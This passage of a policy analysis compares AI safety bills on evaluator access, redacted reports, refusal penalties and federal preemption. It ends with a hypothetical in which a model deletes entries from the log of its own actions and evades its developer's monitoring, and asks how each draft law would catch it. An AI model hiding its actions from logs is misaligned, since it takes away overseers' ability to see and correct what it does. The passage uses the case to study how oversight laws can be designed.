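The FRONTIER Act instead has the Commerce Department review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Lawmakers who want rules first have good reason to copy this, since a rule that can be revised is often worth adopting earlier than a permanent one. But Khan warned that an agency free to update its standards is constantly exposed to influence from the companies that know the most. American law normally requires agencies to publish a proposed change to a binding rule, take comments and give reasons. This process protects against capture, but it also makes revising a rule much slower than a yearly review suggests.

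An expiry date is less necessary for an access duty. If evaluators find nothing for three years, the legislature can reduce their number, but if it removed them all, it would no longer learn whether the danger had returned.

#### Who hears from the evaluators

Under SB 813, verifiers report every year to the state and the legislature about their methods, governance and funding. The state will therefore learn a good deal about the verifiers, but not necessarily what they found at any particular company.

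The FRONTIER Act sends audit reports to the Commerce Department, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who sign up, while the public gets a redacted version. The Act also gives verifiers an unusual reason to point out problems. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but it can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and was ignored.

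This rule punishes missed dangers much more than false alarms. A cautious verifier might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to find. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat punished errors in both directions, but the economists there could compare the first measurement with a second.

OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact their own transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan thought those categories were broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggested giving a regulator the unredacted report and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. The information-first drafter needs that clause because setting a limit requires the redacted details, and the rules-first drafter needs it because enforcing one does too.

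#### Refused access

A penalty for refusing access matters only if it costs the company more than the evaluators' findings would. The FRONTIER Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. That is about 22% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, but about 0.7% for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

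In the European Union, a provider that denies the Commission access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

A rules-first drafter can more simply ban release until testers have finished, so that the company loses sales each day it keeps them out. That works only for models the company wants to sell. A company that would rather use a model internally loses nothing by waiting, so the law would also need fines or a ban on internal use. Under the White House accord and SB 813, a company faces no legal penalty for refusing access.

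#### Federal and state law

Congress began debating whether to preempt state AI laws before it had a serious safety bill. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026, a White House office told Utah's senate leader that Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

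The industry's main argument for preemption is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told Keith's panel that differing state requirements burden small businesses most. His group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI. The cost argument is weaker for rules that cover only developers with billions to spend.

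Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed an information-first version of preemption. Developers would disclose how they handle safety and how they intend their models to behave, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law during a three-year "learning period". Courts would still apply ordinary liability law to any harm. The disclosures would produce some information, but for three years states could not act on it or produce evidence of their own. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" because Congress can see what works in one state before copying it.

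The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would have kept their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children. The bill also gives developers at least a year before they must publish a framework. If preemption began on the day the bill passed, no new state or federal transparency duty would be in force during that year.

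Trahan's November revision makes the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws survive. Amodei also wants this in most areas, and Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in Amodei's essay, strongly agrees. Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so a company couldn't defend careless conduct by showing it had obeyed the regulations. In June, Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

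Under a federal floor, someone still has to decide which law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted. Suppose federal law requires reports on a short list of incidents within three days, and a state requires reports on a much longer list within 15 days. The federal rule is faster, but the state rule is broader. The simplest solution is for the drafters to add a sentence requiring companies to obey both.

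### One testing duty in two orders

Suppose a legislature passes one of two acts that differ in the order of their steps, and either would take effect on 1 January. During the year, covered companies finish six new models. All are harmless except the third, which is ready in June and has a serious fault. When it works with an administrator's tools, it sometimes deletes entries from the log of its own actions.

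The information-first draft, the Access Act, has three clauses:

1. Before each release, a developer admits an evaluator chosen by the agency, who may examine the model, the company's test results and its internal records for as long as the company's own final tests last.
2. The evaluator reports any severe fault to the agency within 72 hours and lists the tests there was no time to run.
3. By 31 December, the agency recommends a minimum testing period to the legislature.

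The rules-first draft, the Testing Act, also has three:

1. No developer may release a new model until outside testers have had it for 20 business days.
2. The testers may query the model and read the company's summary of its own tests.
3. By 31 December, the agency reviews the testing period and may set it anywhere between 10 and 30 days.

In the first five months, the companies finish two models. The companies' own final tests take ten business days per model. Under the Access Act, the evaluators find nothing, but they learn how the companies keep their records. Under the Testing Act, the developer releases each model ten days later than planned.

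In June, the Access Act's evaluator compares the new model's activity log with the company's server records. On the sixth day, she notices that some entries are missing and traces the gaps to the model. The agency has her report by the ninth day. It now knows exactly what is wrong but has no power to delay the release. The company may fix the fault anyway, because ignoring such a report would look terrible in court. But if a rival is about to launch, the company may release the model on the tenth day and promise an update.

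Under the Testing Act, the testers have no server records. On the thirteenth day, the log from one task doesn't match what the model did. The testers suspect their own equipment and ask the company for its records, which it may lawfully withhold. After 20 days, they report an unexplained discrepancy, and the next morning the company may release the model.

The Access Act has therefore shown the agency the cause of the fault but given it no way to fix it, while the Testing Act has provided twice as much time without revealing the cause. The FRONTIER Act might not do much better with this fault. A verifier with access to unredacted records could probably find it, and if the model was evading its developer's monitoring in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report an incident. But the Secretary could suspend the model only for a present or impending risk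 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies fix such faults before a catastrophe is imminent.

The companies finish three more models by December and, under the Access Act, release them after about ten days of testing, like the others. The agency then recommends a minimum testing period, and the legislature may vote on it the following year. The June report is strong evidence that testing matters, but none of the tests lasted longer than ten days, so the agency can't tell the legislature what testers would have found in another ten.

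The agency under the Testing Act knows much less about the June fault but much more about how long tests need to be. It has records of six 20-day tests, with the date of every finding. If nothing new turned up after the thirteenth day, it can cut the testing period to 15 days without a vote. That might be a mistake, since its testers never identified the one serious fault they came across. The extra ten days have delayed the five harmless models by ten business days each, or 50 in total.

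One more clause would fix the worst weakness in each draft. The Access Act could require a company to delay the release of any model with a reported severe fault until the evaluator confirms a fix or the agency publishes its reasons for allowing the release. The Testing Act could entitle testers to any records that would explain a strange result, and pause the 20-day period until they get them. Then, under either act, the June model's release would be delayed and someone would find out why it had deleted the entries.

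Even after the repairs, the Testing Act would delay the harmless models, but its agency would learn what a longer test finds. The Access Act would allow them to be released sooner, and its agency could still learn this by having evaluators keep testing each model for ten business days after its release. This would not delay any release, but any fault the evaluators found would already have reached the public.
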